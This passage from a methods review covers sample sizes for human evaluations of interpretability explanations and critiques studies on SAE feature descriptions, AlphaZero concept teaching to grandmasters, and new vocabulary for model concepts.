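
$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two expected rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that a study of two equally good groups would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The result is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21)/0.01 ≈ 290 answers per group. Telling 75% from 70% would take about 1,250.

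The formula assumes that all the answers are independent, but answers from the same person tend to be alike because some people are better at the task. If each person answers m questions, and answers from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the required number of answers grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With 20 questions per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. Each group then needs about 840 answers, or 42 people.

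Adding participants can't make up for testing too few units. Suppose explanations raise accuracy by 10 points on average, but the gain varies between units with a standard deviation of 15 points. With ten random units, the standard error is at least 15/√10 ≈ 4.7 points, so the 95% interval extends at least 9 points on either side of the estimate, however many people take part. With 100 units, this minimum falls to about 3 points.

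Giving each participant different units is usually a better use of the same budget than asking everyone about the same few. Results from only a few units can be accurate for those units, but they don't provide much evidence about the rest of the network.

### Writing inputs for a language model feature

Most prediction tests give people inputs and ask how a unit will respond. In *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025), participants instead read a description and wrote inputs to match it. This is harder than the forced choice between two photographs because people can't eliminate a wrong option.

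The team developed a small formal language for describing SAE features, in which `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` means any time of day followed by exactly "p.m.". They compared patterns like this with ordinary English descriptions of the same features in GPT-2 Small.

Twenty-four AI experts each read six descriptions, three in each format. For each one, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. Their score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. For example, if the three phrases had activations of 2, 9 and 6 and the near miss had an activation of 1, the score would be 8.

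On 9 of the 12 features, participants scored at least as well on average with the formal patterns as with the English descriptions. Their mistakes show how extra words can mislead a reader. One feature responds to variants of "expected to", but its English description, unlike the formal pattern, added that the phrase indicates anticipation or prediction. A participant therefore wrote a sentence about someone who doesn't know what "expected to" means, intending it as a near miss, but it activated the feature strongly.

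Short patterns could also mislead people. One feature for days of the week responded more strongly to days within full sentences. People who read only the pattern `[:field days of the week:]` often wrote a single word, such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. People who read the English description, which mentioned "specific events", wrote longer phrases that activated it more strongly.

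The comparison between formats is less certain than these examples. If each feature's result were a coin toss, a given format would win at least 9 of 12 features about 7% of the time, and the 9 here include ties. On average, only six people read each description in each format. Boggust and colleagues describe the study as a source of qualitative insight rather than a measurement of reliability, which fits its size.

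The team also chose the 12 features by hand, from those whose descriptions both scored above 75% on automated detection, and checked that the descriptions were accurate. That makes sense for comparing formats, because a false description would be bad in any format. But it means the study can't show how well people understand typical features. The study also had no group without a description.

A participant can also get a good score by offering "hello" as a near miss for the "p.m." feature, even though this doesn't show where the feature stops responding. Researchers could prevent this by writing the near misses themselves or by limiting participants to changing one word of an activating phrase.

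### Medical experts and the best-scoring units

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, tested people with specialist knowledge. They trained SAEs on the vectors that a medical search system uses to match questions with documents. A language model then wrote descriptions of the units, such as "kidney stones" or "infant health".

Five medical experts received descriptions of 30 units, each paired with a passage. They rated whether the unit would be active on the passage, from 1 (definitely not) to 4 (definitely yes). The unit was active in half the cases. Bouchacourt and Brison averaged the five experts' ratings, and the average was right for 27 of the 30 passages. In all three errors, the passage activated the unit when the experts had expected it not to.

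Guessing would produce at least 27 correct answers about four times in a million, so the experts had learned something from the descriptions. A control group without descriptions would matter less here than in most studies, because its members would have had little basis for their answers. But three features of the design made high scores more likely.

The most important limitation is how the units were selected. Bouchacourt and Brison sampled 30 units at random, but only from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, and 60 is about 2% of the 3,072 units in the paper's main SAE. With 27 correct out of 30, the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 97%, but it applies only to units like those 60. If they had sampled from the whole dictionary, the interval would have applied to all of it. This would have taken no extra work, though the score might well have been lower.

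The averaging also helped. If five people are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. The 27 correct answers therefore reflect the performance of a panel of five, and a single reader may do noticeably worse.

Finally, the task left out weaker activations. The paper counted a unit as active on a passage only if it was among the 20 most active units there, and as inactive only if it didn't activate at all. In the main SAE, 64 units are active on each passage, so the task excluded the 44 weakest.

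This also limits how well the test can measure precision. The SAE has separate units for "kidney stones" and "kidney disease". If most of the inactive passages are about unrelated subjects, an expert given the "kidney disease" description for the "kidney stones" unit would still answer mostly correctly. A group given descriptions from neighbouring units would show whether the experts had learned what distinguishes a unit from its neighbours.

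### Two units in an image network

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) showed participants five photographs that strongly activated an SAE unit. Each photograph was divided into 16 squares, with a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each square showing how active the unit was there. Participants had to work out for themselves what the unit responded to and write down their guess. They then predicted the scores for ten new photographs, five from the unit's strongest inputs and five chosen at random.

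The study used two units, one for bare branches and one for water. The average correlation between people's predictions and the real scores was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. An automated method based on the language model Gemma scored 0.66 and 0.88. Most people named the right concept, so finding the concept was easier than predicting how active the unit would be in each square. A reader can't tell from a short label such as "water" whether calm water counts as much as ripples, or how a square with a little water at the edge should score.

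In some photographs, the unit was inactive in every square. Seven of the 16 people in the analysis recognised all or nearly all of these cases, and they had written more detailed explanations than the others. Asking people for a precise written explanation before testing them may therefore help, although people who pay more attention may do better at both tasks.

Chiaburu and colleagues began with 21 people and removed five whose explanations of both units were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know". Removing them is reasonable when checking an automated score against people who had understood the task, but it is a problem for measuring how many people understand the units, since a confusing unit may itself lead people to give vague explanations. If those five people's predictions had a correlation of zero with the real scores, the average correlations for all 21 would be 0.39 and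 0.48.

The two units were also among the most active in a dictionary of 12,288. The results show that some people can form a useful picture of two fairly simple units from five photographs. Even with more participants, the results couldn't be used to estimate how well people would understand the other 12,286.

Chiaburu and colleagues used the study to check their automated score. Across 14 photographs, the score's results had a correlation of 0.62 with people's. The 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be anywhere from weak to strong.

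### Predicting what a language model will do

The participants in these three studies predicted activations rather than a model's answers, which most users of a language model would want explained.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does test predictions of a model's output, with a second model standing in for people. Two copies of a substitute model learn to predict the original model's output from the same training examples, but only one copy receives explanations. The explanation's value is the difference in accuracy:

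$$\mathrm{Sim} = \mathrm{ACC}_{\text{with explanations}} - \mathrm{ACC}_{\text{without}}$$

If the copy with explanations correctly predicts 85% of the outputs and the copy without them predicts 80%, the explanations improve accuracy by 5 percentage points. Subtracting the score without explanations is good practice in studies with people too, because it removes what they could have predicted from the examples alone.

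The substitute is less convincing as a stand-in for a human reader. It has the same architecture as the model it predicts, so it may share tendencies that a person would have to learn. It can also pick up statistical cues that no person would notice. The paper relies on earlier findings that such scores rise with people's ratings of how useful explanations are, but rating an explanation's usefulness is different from using it to predict what a model will do. The explanations also describe which parts of the input mattered, not what any internal unit does.

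A study could ask people to predict the effects of interventions that researchers have already measured. For the question about leftover pills, it could show people the labels of the neuron groups and ask whether removing each group will make harmful replies more or less common. Two of the three labels were misleading, so people who see no labels might do better. The study could then show people the measured effect of removing one group and test them on another, to find out whether seeing effects helps them predict new ones.

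### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Teaching someone an idea they don't already have is the hardest test of an explanation. A reader who sees the word "fur" already knows what fur is and only has to connect it with a unit. But if a network uses a concept that people lack, they have to learn the concept before they can use it to make predictions.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. They searched its network for directions that might represent unfamiliar chess ideas, then tested whether four grandmasters could learn those ideas.

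The search started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one noticeably stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, the team compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with others it considered and rejected. They looked for a direction that gives a higher value at every step of the preferred continuation, or a lower value if the plan is to prevent something. The method also keeps the total size of the direction's weights small, which leaves most of them at zero.

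Suppose a layer has two numbers. The preferred continuation gives the activation vectors (3, 1) and (4, 2), and a rejected one gives (1, 1) and (2, 5). The direction (1, 0) meets the requirement because 3 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 2, but (0, 1) doesn't because 2 is less than 5.

This produced many candidates, which then had to pass two filters:

- **Teachability.** The team took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. It trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on others. For comparison, it trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
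- **Novelty.** The team checked whether activation vectors from AlphaZero's games could rebuild the concept's direction better than vectors from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts were kept, so the grandmasters saw a small, favourable selection of what the search had found. This selection is suitable for testing whether such teaching is possible at all, but it can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

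The lessons contained no descriptions. Each grandmaster first chose moves in four positions illustrating each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's move and calculations for the same positions. Finally, they chose moves in new positions for the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the study tested how well people could predict the network's behaviour. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and puzzle numbers that Schut and colleagues report.

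| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, they went from 13 to 24 correct moves out of 52. All four improved, which would happen one time in 16 if each were equally likely to get better or worse.

Results also varied between concepts. One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's, and the grandmaster who studied it improved from zero to two correct out of four. Another concept favoured space over winning back material, and a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in one position before the lesson rejected AlphaZero's move in a new one afterwards. The scores may understate what people learned, because in the final test the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their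 notes but played a different one.

The team compared its student network with one trained on random positions, but describes no similar control to show what the grandmasters had learned. Such a control matters because students trained on one concept also got better at random positions, though by less. After seeing AlphaZero's answers to a dozen puzzles, a grandmaster might have learned that the natural move was usually wrong, or that AlphaZero often plays quiet moves that prepare something on the other side of the board. Either belief would be true of AlphaZero and could improve the grandmaster's score even if the grandmaster hadn't learned the concept being taught.

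The puzzles used before and after the lesson were also different, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that one set may have been harder than the other. With so few puzzles, a slightly easier second set could account for much of the gain.

Four participants are enough for a better design. Two grandmasters could study concept A and two could study concept B, and all four could take tests on both concepts before and after studying. If players improve more on the concept they studied, general practice can't explain the difference. Swapping the two sets of positions between players would control for one set being harder than the other. The result would still be uncertain with only four people, but it would be evidence about whether they had learned a particular concept.

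### New words for a network's concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples alone, which takes considerable skill. Other people may need a name for a concept before they can discuss it or use it in a description.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing new words. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and treat interpretability as a problem of communication between the two. The new words could stand for human concepts that people want to teach a model, or for a model's concepts that people need to learn. A useful word would be general enough to apply in many contexts but specific enough to carry precise information.

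In one demonstration, researchers introduce a new word that controls the length of a language model's replies and another that makes its replies more varied. People already had the concepts of length and variety, so these examples support the idea that a model can learn a new word from people, but they don't show that people can learn a word for something only the model represents.

The study design above could test this. Suppose the fur unit responds equally to fur, dry grass and feather boas, and a team calls this property "strandy". One group learns the word from 12 examples and several near misses. A second group sees the same pictures without the word, and a third reads the phrase "fine, stringy texture". All three then predict the unit's activation on new photographs.

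If people shown the word with the pictures do no better than people shown only the pictures, then both groups are learning from the pictures. The word could still be useful if it helps people remember the concept a month later or explain it to someone else, and researchers could test both.

A new word can also make people think they understand more than they do. Two people who use "strandy" confidently may have learned it from different pictures and disagree about whether it applies to spaghetti. Researchers can check for this by asking people who learned the word separately to sort the same new photographs, then comparing their answers with one another's and with the unit's activations.
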